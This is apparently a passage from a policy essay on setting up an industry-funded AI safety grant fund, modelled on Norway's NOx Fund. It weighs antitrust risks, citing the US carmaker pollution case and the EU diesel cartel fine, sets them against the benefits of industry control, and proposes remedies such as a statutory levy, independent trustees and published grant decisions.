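Competitors that cooperate on safety can also agree to do less of it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's largest carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over talks about cleaning NOx from diesel exhaust. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed on the size of the tanks for the urea solution that SCR systems use. According to the Commission, they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so.

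An AI fund could produce a similar agreement. If its members jointly decided that a certain monitor was good enough to earn a grant, they might also tacitly agree not to install a better one.

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint projects. Courts must weigh a project's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. If the companies notify the authorities within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later wins an antitrust suit over the project can recover only the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. The law covers joint research and testing, so it would suit a shared test for biological risks better than a fund that charges rivals a common fee and pays for each company's own equipment. It doesn't protect companies that exchange price or cost information that the project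 doesn't need, or that agree to delay their products.

A fund created by an American state might need close public supervision. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had tried to stop other businesses from whitening teeth. The court held that such a board is immune from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Norway's arrangement, under which the state can't instruct the fund, would probably fail that test. Congress could avoid the problem by writing an exemption into federal law.

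The European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they bring benefits such as technical progress, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Joint research by competitors is automatically exempt if their combined market share is at most 25%. The leading AI developers together would probably exceed that and have to show that the fund meets those four conditions. Government encouragement isn't a defence if the companies were free to refuse, so a voluntary agreement like Norway's would still have to comply.

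Another risk is that a rival on the board could use the information in a company's grant application, which would describe the company's weaknesses, costs and perhaps release plans.

### The case for industry control

Industry control also has advantages. The NOx Fund's staff and consultants know ships and engines well. Grieg and colleagues found that the fund had improved emission data and spread knowledge of available technology, which probably made firms adopt it sooner. In AI, the people who best understand how a safeguard can fail often work for the developers.

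An industry fund can also move quickly. The NOx Fund usually decided on applications within five or six weeks. The British government announced its plan for a gambling levy in October 2023, started charging it 18 months later and took another year to hand over GambleAware's work. An AI safeguard could be out of date after two and a half years.

Companies may also be more willing to pay if they have some control over the money. Norwegian firms fought the tax but accepted the fund. Firms that support a scheme are also more likely to share information and suggest good projects. This argument for company control is weaker if firms support the scheme mainly because it costs them less than the alternative.

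### Ways to limit capture

These advantages don't require companies to control every decision. The main remedies deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trustees | Companies voting on their own or their rivals' grants | Pressure from donors who can stop paying |
| Levy set by the state | A board lowering its members' fees | Lobbying of the legislature |
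| Published grant decisions | Hidden favours | Grants for safeguards that companies would have bought anyway |
| Expiry date | A fund that lasts indefinitely without review | Renewal based on the industry's own studies |
| State-run fund | Direct control by members | Slow decisions, lobbying and a lack of expertise |

A levy set by law would probably help most. It would remove the members' power over the fee and reduce the competition problem, because a tax isn't an agreement between rivals. Without such a levy, independent trustees would help much less. GambleAware had no gambling executives among its trustees in its last years, but people still doubted its independence because the companies decided how much to give.

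With a fixed levy, independent trustees could choose the projects. Company engineers could advise on technical questions but shouldn't vote or see rivals' applications. The trustees' independence would also depend on who appointed them. The proposed shipping research fund would have given the industry a majority on the committee that nominated its board, which is too much if the board is meant to be independent.

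Publishing decisions takes little effort, but an AI fund would have to time it carefully, because a notice that a developer had just received money to fix a particular security weakness would be useful to a thief. The fund could publish the recipient, amount and general purpose immediately, and the technical details after the developer had installed the safeguard. It should also publish every case in which the trustees rejected the technical advisers' recommendation. Those records would allow the test for favouritism that nobody has published for Norway.

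An expiry date works only if the decision to renew rests on independent evidence. The state could reserve 1% of the levy for evaluations that a public body commissions. A levy of $500 million a year would provide $5 million. The evaluators would need a legal right to the members' data, including data on rejected applications, and would have to report well before the state began negotiating an extension.

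A fully state-run fund would be the safest choice if the state had enough people who understood the technology. Until it does, a fund run by trustees, with a fixed levy and outside evaluators, would probably keep more of the industry's knowledge than a state-run fund, while giving companies less control than they have in Norway. The law creating the fund should also state that paying the levy doesn't exempt a developer from any other safety rule.
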